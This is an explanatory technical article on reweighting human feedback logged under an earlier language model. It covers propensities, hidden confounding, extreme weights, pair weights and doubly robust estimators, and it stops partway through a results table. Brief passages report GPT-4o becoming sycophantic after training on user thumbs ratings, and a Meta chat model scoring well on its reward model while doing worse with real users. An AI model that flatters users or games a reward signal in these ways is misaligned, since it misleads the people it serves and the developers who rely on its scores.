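# Reweighting human feedback collected under an earlier model when the selection probabilities are uncertain

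## Feedback logged under an earlier model, and what reweighting corrects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers collect ratings or choices, fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Human judgements are slow and expensive to gather, so developers often train or test a new model on judgements of an older model's responses.

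Feedback logged under an earlier model overrepresents the kinds of responses that model tended to write, and it covers only the prompts and people that happened to come along. Medical statisticians face the same problem because doctors do not assign treatments at random. They usually correct for it by estimating how likely each patient was to get the treatment they received, then giving more weight to the unlikely cases. Developers can reweight human feedback in the same way, but how far this corrects the problem depends on how much they know about how the log was collected.

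### How judgements become a reward model

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A developer fine-tunes a language model on example answers, samples two responses to each prompt from it, and asks a person which is better. The developer trains a reward model on those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to move the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point.

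Feedback from deployed products is messier. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a Meta chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta logs user conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, prunes near-duplicate prompts and limits any one chat character to 3% of the sample. Annotators rank pairs of responses, some from a pool of models and some from a rewriting prompt. Users also provide signals when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the company withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment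 was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

To turn choices between two responses into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response $a_1$ to response $a_0$, for prompt $x$, is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

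If two responses have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to choose either. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 0.73 probability of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,a_w)-r(x,a_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $a_w$ is the response the person chose and $a_l$ is the one they passed over. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, because only the gap matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the assumption that people choose this way as a useful approximation that often works well. Developers use the same logistic function to predict whether a person will give a single response a thumbs-up.

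The reward model is trained to minimize the average loss over the pairs in the log, so if it cannot fit everything, it will fit what the old model wrote often and fit the rest poorly.

### Policies, propensities and weights

The *logging policy*, $\pi_0$, is the earlier model that produced the responses people judged, together with its sampling settings and any filters on its output. The *target policy*, $\pi$, is the model the developer now wants to train or evaluate. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) studied this arrangement for search engines and ad placement, and described the logged data as biased and incomplete because it over-represents whatever the old system favoured and contains no feedback on what that system did not show. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) examined whether human rankings of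 one language model's responses could predict how well another model would do.

Everything turns on the *propensity*, the probability with which the process selected a given record. In the simplest case that is $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the chance that the old model would give response $a$ to prompt $x$. One divided by the propensity is the *inverse propensity weight*. If a kind of answer had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, each logged instance stands in for ten prompts, nine of which got some other answer. The *importance weight* generalises this to any target: it is $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the probability of the record under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. With $y_i$ as the rating on record $i$, the estimated value of the target policy is

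$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i .$$

Response $a$ appears in the log with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$. Multiplying this probability by the weight $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves $\pi(a\mid x)$, so the expected weighted rating equals the average rating under $\pi$, without any model of human taste.

Practitioners often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. These *normalised weights* keep the estimate inside the range of the ratings but introduce a small bias, which typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018, *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*).

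Reweighting cannot supply ratings for responses that the new model gives but the old model would never have given. It therefore requires *overlap*, the condition that every response the target depends on had a real chance of appearing in the log. Swaminathan and Joachims observe that without overlap, one can easily construct cases in which learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so overlap holds in theory. In practice, a response with a probability of $10^{-40}$ will not appear in any log.

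### A worked example with two answer styles

Suppose a log holds 500 easy prompts and 500 hard ones, each with one answer and a record of whether a person approved of it. The old model gave a detailed answer with probability 0.1 on easy prompts and 0.8 on hard ones, and a brief answer otherwise. People approve of 80% of detailed answers and 90% of brief answers to easy prompts, and 50% of detailed answers and 30% of brief answers to hard prompts. If every count equals its expected value, the log looks like this.

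| Prompt | Answer | Logged | Propensity | Weight | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Detailed | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 40 |
| Easy | Brief | 450 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 405 |
| Hard | Detailed | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 200 |
| Hard | Brief | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 30 |

Counting straight from the log, detailed answers won approval 240 times out of 450, a rate of 0.533, and brief answers 435 times out of 550, a rate of 0.791. Brief looks far better. But most of the detailed answers went to hard prompts, where people approve of less whatever the style. Weighting undoes this:

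$$\text{detailed: } \frac{10\times 40+1.25\times 200}{10\times 50+1.25\times 400}=\frac{650}{1000}=0.65, \qquad \text{brief: } \frac{1.11\times 405+5\times 30}{1.11\times 450+5\times 100}=\frac{600}{1000}=0.60 .$$

The ranking reverses. These are the rates that each style would earn if the model used it on all thousand prompts.

The old model earned 675 approvals in 1,000, a rate of 0.675. A developer who relied on the raw figures and switched to brief answers everywhere would expect an approval rate of 0.79 but get 0.60, which is worse than before. Detailed answers everywhere would also fall short of the old model, at 0.65. Answering easy prompts briefly and hard ones in detail would do best, at 0.70, and the same weights can be used to estimate that policy's approval rate.

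This reversal has occurred in real data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known comparison of kidney-stone treatments in which open surgery succeeded for 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure for 83%. Surgery nevertheless did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), because doctors had sent the easier cases to the less invasive procedure. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) uses the same case to show that weighting by inverse action probabilities leads to the correct recommendation. Applied to Bottou and colleagues' counts, these weights give success rates of about 83% for surgery and about 78% for the less invasive procedure.

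In the two-style example, detailed answers do better only on hard prompts, and they lead overall only if easy prompts make up less than two-thirds of the total. An estimate of which style is better therefore means little until the developer has specified which prompts the new model will face. The kidney stone comparison doesn't depend on the mix of patients in this way, because surgery does better for both kinds.

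### What this does to a reward model

A reward model that takes both the prompt's difficulty and the answer's style as inputs, and can score each combination separately, will learn all four approval rates from the unweighted log if there is enough data for each combination. A reward model that can score only style will learn that brief answers are better, and the language model trained on it will drift towards brief answers to hard questions. Weighting matters to the extent that the reward model is too simple to represent the true approval rates.

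Ackermann and colleagues make this argument in general form. They assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. The best available fit then depends on which responses count most, and the best fit for the old model's responses is generally not the best fit for the new one's. More data from the old model does not close the gap. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model with each logged pair's loss multiplied by

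$$w=\frac{\pi(a_w\mid x)\,\pi(a_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(a_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(a_l\mid x)} .$$

The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers $a_w$ to $a_l$. Both cancel, assuming that the new model faces the same prompts and that people's preference between two given responses does not depend on which model produced them.

In their experiments, a large reward model stood in for human judges. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, ordinary RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and three rounds of training with reweighted reward models raised this to 73.6%. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the weights. The method also changes the starting point that the model is penalised for moving away from. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the complete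 method with two rounds reached 68.6%. The experiments also flattened the weights until they were almost equal. The results therefore support retraining in stages more strongly than they support the weights.

There is stronger evidence that reward models become unreliable outside their training data. Nie and colleagues report that Meta's twelfth version beat its predecessor on user prompts 70.7% of the time by the reward model's scores, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta attributed this to pushing the model into regions where the reward model was unreliable.

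### Covariate shift and hidden confounding

So far, the log has contained everything that influenced the old model's choices. The model treated easy and hard prompts differently, but the log recorded each prompt's difficulty and the probability of each style. The gap between log and target is then a *covariate shift*, a difference in inputs that recorded variables fully explain. Weighting removes this gap if there is overlap and the propensities are correct.

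Without the difficulty column, the best available estimate of the propensity is 0.45 for every detailed answer and 0.55 for every brief one, because 450 of the 1,000 logged answers are detailed. All detailed answers then get the same weight, so the "corrected" rate is 0.533, the same as the raw rate. Nothing in the remaining columns shows the error. Difficulty has become a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded cause that affects both what the process selected and how people judged it.

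Both halves of that definition are necessary. A rater's bad mood lowers ratings but doesn't affect what the old model wrote, so it adds noise without bias. The random numbers used in the model's sampling affect what it wrote but not raters' taste, so they don't add bias either, and they make the correction possible.

User history is a more likely source of confounding. Suppose the old model could see a user's earlier conversations and gave longer answers to people who had asked for them, and those people also tend to approve of long answers. If the log keeps only the current prompt, length and approval share a cause that an analyst cannot adjust for. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a past agent acted on information missing from the data. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of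 Logs*, describe the same pattern one step earlier, when users choose the model themselves. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate it more generously.

Missing history does less damage if the developer saved each response's probability, given that history, when the response was generated. Weights built from those saved probabilities already account for the history, so the weighted average is still correct. The bias appears when someone computes the probabilities afterwards from the remaining columns. Swaminathan and Joachims assume that the system records these probabilities as it runs, which takes little effort if planned in advance but is often impossible to do later.

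Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, distinguish two propensities. The *nominal propensity*, $\tilde e(a\mid x)=P(A=a\mid X=x)$, is the probability of selection given only the recorded variables. The *true propensity*, $e(a\mid x,y)=P(A=a\mid X=x,\,Y(a)=y)$, also depends on $Y(a)$, the rating that response $a$ would receive. If the two are equal for every $x$, $a$ and $y$, there is no hidden confounding. An analyst can estimate the nominal propensity from the log, but not the true one, because it depends on the ratings that unseen responses would have received. For the same reason, no test on the log can show that the two are equal. The analyst can only place the true propensity in a range around the nominal value, such as 0.65, and the width of that range depends on how strong a hidden cause the analyst allows for.

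Kallus and Zhou recount a medical case that shows how badly this can go. An observational study of hormone replacement therapy suggested that it cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, the researchers stopped the treatment arm early because heart disease had risen dangerously. Bottou and colleagues found that splitting clicks on Bing advertisements by one recorded variable reversed their first impression of the data, and they warn that unknown confounders might reverse it again.

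### Wrong propensities and extreme weights

Even with no hidden cause, weights can fail. Return to the full log and suppose that the developer has to estimate the old model's habits and puts the chance of a detailed answer to an easy prompt at 0.05 instead of 0.1. The weight on those fifty answers doubles from 10 to 20, and the normalised figure for detailed answers becomes

$$\frac{20\times 40+1.25\times 200}{20\times 50+1.25\times 400}=\frac{1050}{1500}=0.70 .$$

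Without normalising, the estimate would be 1,050 approvals in 1,000 prompts, which is impossible, so the developer could at least tell that something was wrong. The same error of 0.05 on hard prompts, 0.75 instead of 0.8, would move the normalised estimate only from 0.65 to 0.645. Weights depend on the ratio of the two probabilities, so small errors matter most when propensities are small, which is also when the developer has the least data to estimate them.

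Correct weights have a cost of their own. The fifty detailed answers to easy prompts carry as much total weight as the four hundred to hard ones, so the estimate leans heavily on a few records. The usual gauge is the *effective sample size*, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$\frac{(50\times 10+400\times 1.25)^2}{50\times 10^2+400\times 1.25^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{5{,}625}\approx 178 .$$

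The effective sample size falls as the target policy moves further from the old model's behavior. The 450 detailed answers are equivalent to about 178 equally weighted ones. The better policy, which answers easy prompts briefly and hard ones in detail, uses 850 records and has an effective sample size of about 847, because it stays close to what the old model did.

The reversal is uncertain because the numbers are so small. If the number of answers in each cell is treated as fixed, the weighted lead of 0.05 for detailed answers has a standard error of about 0.04. The raw lead of 0.26 for brief answers has a standard error of about 0.03, so a developer who looked only at error bars would trust the raw result, which is wrong.

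Effective sample size is a rule of thumb, which Elvira and colleagues criticize because its derivation relies on several approximations, its formula ignores the ratings, and it never drops below 1 even when the true variance is infinite. *balance* (2023), which documents a software package for survey weighting, notes that the related design effect assumes no correlation between weights and outcomes. In the example, the formula overstates the standard error for detailed answers, implying about 0.036 where a direct calculation gives 0.031. It also does not detect bias. The estimate from the log without the difficulty column is wrong, even though all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is the full 450.

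Both problems are much worse for real responses than in the example with two styles. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If the new model gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old one did, the importance weight is about 145. A 1% error per token in the estimated propensity compounds in the same way.

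*A Distributionally-Robust Framework for Nuisance in Causal Effect Estimation* (Tanimoto, 2025) separates the error from wrong propensities from the error due to unstable weights, and offers a remedy for each. Worst-case reweighting is meant to address wrong propensities by training the model against the least favourable values in a plausible set, so that a good result does not depend on one estimate, such as 0.05, being right. To reduce instability, weight regularisation shrinks, caps or penalises large weights, adding some bias so that a handful of records does not determine the result.

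## Working out the selection probabilities behind a preference dataset

Both remedies start from a set of propensities, so the developer first has to work out where those come from. A preference dataset rarely has just one. Someone wrote a prompt, a model answered it, the product showed some of the answers, and somebody judged them or closed the window. Each step had its own probability, and the probability of the whole record is their product:

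$$P(\text{record})=P(u,x)\;P(m\mid\cdot)\;P(a_1,a_0\mid\cdot)\;P(\text{shown}\mid\cdot)\;P(j\mid\cdot)\;P(\text{judged}\mid\cdot).$$

Here $u$ is the user, $x$ the prompt, $m$ the model with its settings, $a_1$ and $a_0$ the two responses, and $j$ the person who judges them. Each dot stands for everything that happened earlier. The importance weight is this product under the target divided by the same product under the log. Any step that works the same way in both cancels, so the developer needs probabilities only for the rest.

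### What selected each record

In the table, "recorded" means the system could have saved the exact probability when it acted. "Estimable" means a developer can fit the probability from recorded variables, and the fitted value is a nominal propensity.

| Selection step | Status of its probability | Counterpart in a medical study |
|---|---|---|
| A user arrives and writes a prompt | Unknown; at best estimable as a ratio between kinds of prompt in the log and the target | Which patients come to the clinic, and with what complaint |
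| The system picks a model and its settings | Recorded if the system picks at random; usually unknown if users choose | Which doctor the patient sees |
| The model writes its responses | Recorded if the system saved it; estimable if the old weights survive | Which treatment the doctor chooses |
| Filters and pairing rules decide what appears | Estimable if the developer can rerun the rules; otherwise unknown | Hospital rules that block some treatments |
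| Someone receives the responses to judge | Recorded if the system assigns annotators at random; unknown if users judge answers to their own prompts | Which clinician assesses the outcome |
| That person gives a judgement | Estimable if the log keeps the silent cases, though it may depend on the judgement itself | Which patients return for follow-up |

In a hospital, the probability of a treatment is hard to work out because the choice took place in a doctor's head. In a preference dataset, the corresponding step ran on a computer that could have saved the exact probability, and the human steps around it are the hard ones. The comparison is weakest for prompts, because nobody can list every prompt a user might have typed the way a trial can list its eligible patients. The probability of a particular prompt therefore has no clear meaning, and developers usually avoid the problem by keeping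 the logged prompts as the target distribution.

Paid annotation makes the selection probabilities for the judging step much easier to work out. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) points out that crowdsourcing platforms often assign texts to readers at random, which makes the dataset a randomised experiment. If each reader gets one text drawn uniformly from $n$, every text has a probability of $1/n$. This doesn't hold when readers choose their own texts. People who use hate speech, for example, are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings may learn to keep some of the hate speech.

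Datasets also differ in how many people contributed to them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that 143 people contributed the 338,704 conversations in a widely used Anthropic dataset, or about 2,400 each. On the Chatbot Arena platform, 90,051 people contributed 243,329 conversations, fewer than three each. A developer could estimate each annotator's habits from the Anthropic data but would have few people to generalise from. The Chatbot Arena data covers many more people but contains almost no information about any one of them.

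### Choices as potential outcomes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply a framework used in medical statistics to preference data. The prompt and the two responses together are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. Each person has a *potential outcome* $Z(x;a_1,a_0)$ for every prompt and pair of responses, equal to 1 if they would prefer $a_1$ and 0 if they would prefer $a_0$. The log contains a person's choices only for the pairs they saw, but three assumptions let a developer infer the average of the unobserved outcomes.

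*Consistency* requires that the recorded choice $Z$ equals the potential outcome for the texts that the person saw. If people favour whichever response appears on the left, the same texts can produce two different choices, and the developer has to add screen position to the definition of the treatment. *Unconfoundedness* requires that the potential outcomes are independent of which prompt and responses the person got. *Positivity* requires that every prompt and pair had a probability strictly between 0 and 1 of appearing, which is the overlap condition extended to all possible texts. Together they give

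$$E[Z(x;a_1,a_0)]=E[Z(x;a_1,a_0)\mid x,a_1,a_0]=E[Z\mid x,a_1,a_0].$$

Unconfoundedness justifies the first step, because it means people who saw this pair are no different from people in general. Consistency justifies the second. Positivity ensures that a large enough log will contain people who saw this pair. The left side is what everyone would choose, and the right side is a rate the developer can estimate from the log.

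Under the Bradley–Terry model, inverting the logistic function turns that rate into a reward gap:

$$r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_0)=\log\frac{P(Z=1\mid x,a_1,a_0)}{1-P(Z=1\mid x,a_1,a_0)}.$$

Preference data determine only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt, because adding the same amount to all of a prompt's rewards changes no choice rate. A score of 5 on a joke and 2 on a medical question therefore does not show that the model is better at jokes. The data are enough to calculate the difference in average reward between two policies on the same prompts, because the added amounts cancel, but not either policy's average reward.

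The gap also describes the crowd as a whole, and it may differ from the average of individual gaps. Suppose a quarter of people have a reward gap of +4 in favour of $a_1$ and the rest have a gap of −1. The average gap is +0.25, but the crowd chooses $a_1$ only 44.7% of the time, which the formula converts to a gap of −0.21. The reward model would therefore rank $a_1$ lower even though the average gap favours it, because strong preferences count for less in choices than in averages.

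Unconfoundedness is the assumption most at risk when users write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on these records will overestimate how much the public likes jargon. Recording who is an expert would solve this if experts and non-experts both saw every kind of answer, because adjusting for expertise requires positivity to hold within each group.

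Text data can't realistically satisfy positivity in its literal form, because almost every possible response is missing from every log. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition on features such as tone, completeness and length. If these features capture everything that affects the reward, a log only needs to contain every combination of them. Even that can be difficult, because complete answers tend to be long and few are also succinct.

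### The weight of a response pair

The product at the start of this section simplifies a great deal if a single old model wrote both responses independently and every pair went to a judge. The probability of a record is then the probability of the prompt, times the probability of each response, times the probability of the choice $z$. Dividing the target's version by the log's version gives

$$\frac{p(x)\,\pi(a_1\mid x)\,\pi(a_0\mid x)\,P(z\mid x,a_1,a_0)}{p(x)\,\pi_0(a_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(a_0\mid x)\,P(z\mid x,a_1,a_0)}=\frac{\pi(a_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(a_1\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi(a_0\mid x)}{\pi_0(a_0\mid x)}.$$

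Ackermann and colleagues use this weight. If the new model receives different prompts, the prompt terms do not cancel, and the weight needs an extra factor for how much more or less common each kind of prompt becomes.

The two response terms can be calculated separately and multiplied only because the system drew the responses independently. Some developers instead sample eight responses and show the best and worst by some score, or ask a model to rewrite the first response to get the second. Reweighting these pairs requires the joint probability of the two responses, because multiplying two separate ratios will give the wrong weight.

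Multiplying two ratios makes the weights much more unequal. On the easy prompts in the earlier example, the old model gave a detailed answer with probability 0.1. If the new model does so with probability 0.5, a single detailed answer gets a weight of 5, and a single brief one gets 0.56. A pair of detailed answers gets a weight of 25, a mixed pair 2.8 and a pair of brief answers 0.31. For single answers, the effective sample size is 36% of the number collected. For pairs it is 0.36 squared, or 13%.

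Some tasks need only one of the two ratios. For example, estimating how often the new model's responses would beat the old model's requires reweighting only one side of each comparison, because the other side already comes from the old model.

### When weighting is unnecessary

For a given prompt and pair, the expected training loss is lowest when the reward model predicts the true choice rate. Multiplying that loss by a positive weight does not change where the minimum is. If the reward model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters predicts the true rate for every pair, that setting minimises both the weighted and the unweighted loss. With adequate coverage and no hidden confounding, the model therefore converges to the true rates without weights. Weights would only add noise in that case, so the developer should leave them out.

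Weights can help when a reward model is too simple, but they cannot make up for missing coverage or hidden confounding. If coverage is missing, several reward models can fit the log equally well but give different predictions for comparisons outside it. Hidden confounding makes the choice rate in the log the wrong target for the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is also sensitive to misspecification. It skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices, treating the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a language model too constrained to represent their true rewards. People's preferences stay the same and the log covers every pair, but the result depends on how often each pair is compared. DPO improves the model if comparisons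 between the first two responses greatly outnumber the rest, but with other proportions it makes the model worse or leaves it unchanged.

### Recovering the response probabilities

Even $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the most mechanical part of the record, is easy to get wrong. Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Developers often sample at a *temperature* below 1, which sharpens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the rarer token appears with probability 0.012. Its inverse propensity weight is 82, but a developer who used the model's raw probability would compute 10. Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of $p$. With $p=0.9$ the rarer token never appears, so the data lack the overlap that language models have in theory,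 and reweighting cannot restore it.

Filters change the probabilities in a similar way. In the example with two answer styles, suppose a filter rejects half of the detailed answers to easy prompts, and the system redraws until an answer passes. Users then see a detailed answer with probability $0.05/0.95$, or 0.053, so the correct weight is 19. A developer who forgets the filter and uses the saved probability of 0.1 gives these answers a weight of 10. The normalised estimates become 0.603 for detailed answers and 0.608 for brief ones, which again reverses the ranking, since the true rates are 0.65 and 0.60.

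Some logs contain responses from several models. Suppose two models each answered a random half of the prompts. The first gives a particular response with probability 0.01, the second with probability 0.0001, and the new model with probability 0.01. If the second model wrote the logged response, dividing by that model's own probability gives a weight of 100. Dividing by the average of the two, 0.00505, gives a weight of about 2 whichever model wrote it. Both methods are correct on average, provided each model could have given every response that matters. Averaging is far more stable, but it requires running every source model on every response. When the source models are unavailable, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, suggest fine-tuning a model on the logged responses and using its probabilities instead, which gives only a nominal propensity.

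Having the old model's weights does not fully determine the selection probabilities either, because developers usually generate text with software built for speed and train with different software. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two on identical weights. The average difference in token probability was small, but for a few tokens the difference reached 1.0, the largest possible. In some places, the most likely token also differed. *FP8-RL* (2026) attributes such gaps to differences in numerical precision, low-level code and the way the work is split across chips, and cites evidence that rounding errors build up as a response gets longer.

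Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this error from the real change in the model. For each token they write

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the sampling software used, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the training software's probabilities under the old and new weights. The policy lag is the change that an importance weight should capture. The numerical discrepancy becomes an error in the weight if a developer recomputes old probabilities in the training software, because $q$ is the distribution that produced the text.

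Small errors in the same direction add up over a long response and make its weight useless, but independent errors partly cancel. If each token's log-probability is off by an independent random amount of about 0.01, the total error over 500 tokens is typically about 0.22, which changes the weight by a factor of only 1.25.

Li and colleagues trained a small model on a number puzzle for 40 steps to test the effect of each kind of mismatch. With matched software and up-to-date weights, the model reached 46.5% accuracy. When the sampler ran at reduced precision, accuracy was 26.4% without correction and 43.2% with truncated importance weights. When the sampler kept the model's initial weights throughout, accuracy was 0.2% without correction and 20.9% with the same correction. An automatic check supplied the rewards, so the experiment did not measure human judgement. The results suggest that an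 out-of-date model is a bigger problem than rounding, and human feedback is often much more than 40 steps old.

People judge whole responses, so their feedback needs to be weighted by the product of the probability ratios for all tokens in the response. Reinforcement learning software often corrects each token separately instead. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a token's ratio corrects the choice of that token given the preceding text, but not the probability of that text.

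A developer can avoid most of these problems by saving the necessary information when the responses are sampled. Li and colleagues recommend that the sampler report the distribution it drew from, after temperature and truncation, and that the system pass on the tokens as well as the text. If a log keeps only text, retokenizing it can give a different sequence with a different probability. They also advise against filtering by reward or setting long responses aside for later, because both make the remaining sample depend on the outcome.

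### A platform that sets its own selection probabilities

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, shows what a developer can do when one of these probabilities is under full control. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one before learning their names. Chiang and colleagues chose pairs unevenly on purpose, favouring those whose win rates would gain most in precision from another vote. The system computes the probability $P_t(b)$ of showing pair $b$ before each vote $t$, so they can estimate the pair's win rate without bias:

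$$\hat\theta(b)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{B_t=b\}\,Z_t}{P_t(b)},$$

where $B_t$ is the pair shown, $Z_t$ is the vote, $T$ is the number of votes, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A vote on a pair with a probability of 0.02 counts 50 times. The probabilities depend on earlier votes, but this does no harm because the system knows them at each draw.

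Chiang and colleagues apply the same inverse weights when they fit Bradley–Terry scores to rank the models. The weights matter whenever the Bradley–Terry assumptions don't hold exactly. For example, three models might beat one another in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, all three would get the same score. If A is compared with B ten times as often as each other pair is compared, the unweighted fit puts A first and B last, and inverse weighting restores the tie.

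*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena's ranking, points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), answers that the scores are reweighted and therefore "remain unbiased" however Arena sets the sampling probabilities. That is reasonable for pairs that the platform shows, but the policy also requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, so two unreleased models never meet. Reweighting cannot supply the missing comparison, so the two models can be compared only through the Bradley–Terry assumption.

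The known probability also covers only the choice of models. Visitors choose whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote. When Chiang and colleagues published their paper, 77% of conversations were in English. The scores therefore describe the preferences of Arena's voters on the prompts they submit. A developer who wanted to train on the votes would also need the probability of each response under the model that generated it. Arena has published its ranking code and shares portions of its data, but its policy does not commit it to releasing the response probabilities or the probability of each pairing.

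### Combining weights with a preference model

Most developers have an imperfect estimate of the response probabilities and an imperfect model of what people prefer. Xu and colleagues combine the two so that accuracy in one can make up for errors in the other. They estimate $p(\pi)$, the chance that a person prefers the new model's response to one from the old model. Let $g(x,a,a')$ be the true probability that people prefer $a$ to $a'$, and let $\hat g$ be a model of it.

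The *direct* estimator draws responses from the new model and asks $\hat g$ how they would do against the logged ones:

$$\hat p_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x_i,a,a_{1i})+\hat g(x_i,a,a_{0i})\big].$$

The *importance-sampling* estimator ignores $\hat g$ and reweights the real choices. With $\hat w(a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)$, where $\hat\pi_0$ is the estimated logging policy, it is

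$$\hat p_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat w(a_{1i})\,z_i+\hat w(a_{0i})\,(1-z_i)\big].$$

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct one and uses the weights only to correct its mistakes on the logged pairs:

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}}=\hat p_{\text{DM}}+\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat w(a_{1i})-\hat w(a_{0i})\big]\big[z_i-\hat g(x_i,a_{1i},a_{0i})\big].$$

If $\hat g$ is correct, the last bracket averages zero for every pair, and wrong weights multiply nothing. If the weights are correct, the added term equals the direct estimator's error on average, with the opposite sign. In general, provided that $\hat g$ gives probabilities that sum to 1 when the two responses swap places, the bias is

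$$E\big[(w-\hat w)(\hat g-g)\big],$$

where $w$ is the true weight of $a_1$, and $\hat g$ and $g$ compare $a_1$ with $a_0$. This product is zero if either error is zero.

In an example of this effect, the old model gives a detailed answer to easy prompts with probability 0.1, and the new model always gives one. When people compare a detailed answer with a brief one, 40% prefer the detailed one, and they split evenly between two detailed answers. The new model's true win rate against the old model is $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.4=0.41$. The table shows the average estimate of this win rate when the developer assumes that the old model's probability of a detailed answer is 0.05, that 70% of people prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, or both.

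| Probability of a detailed answer | Preference for detailed over brief | Direct | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.4 (correct) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.7 (wrong) | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 (wrong) | 0.4 (correct) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 (wrong) | 0.7 (wrong) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

When both parts are badly wrong, as in the last row, the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.27, exactly as much as the direct estimate. The method does best when both parts are slightly wrong, because the product of two small errors is even smaller.

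Xu and colleagues tested this with film reviews. A language model completed reviews from their first five words, and a sentiment classifier took the place of the human judge, so the true preferences were known. They made the preference model wrong by replacing it with random numbers between 0 and 1, and made the response probabilities wrong by taking them from a model that lacked the real one's fine-tuning. The table gives the root mean squared error in the estimated win rate for a seven-billion-parameter model.

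| What was wrong | 500 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.02 |
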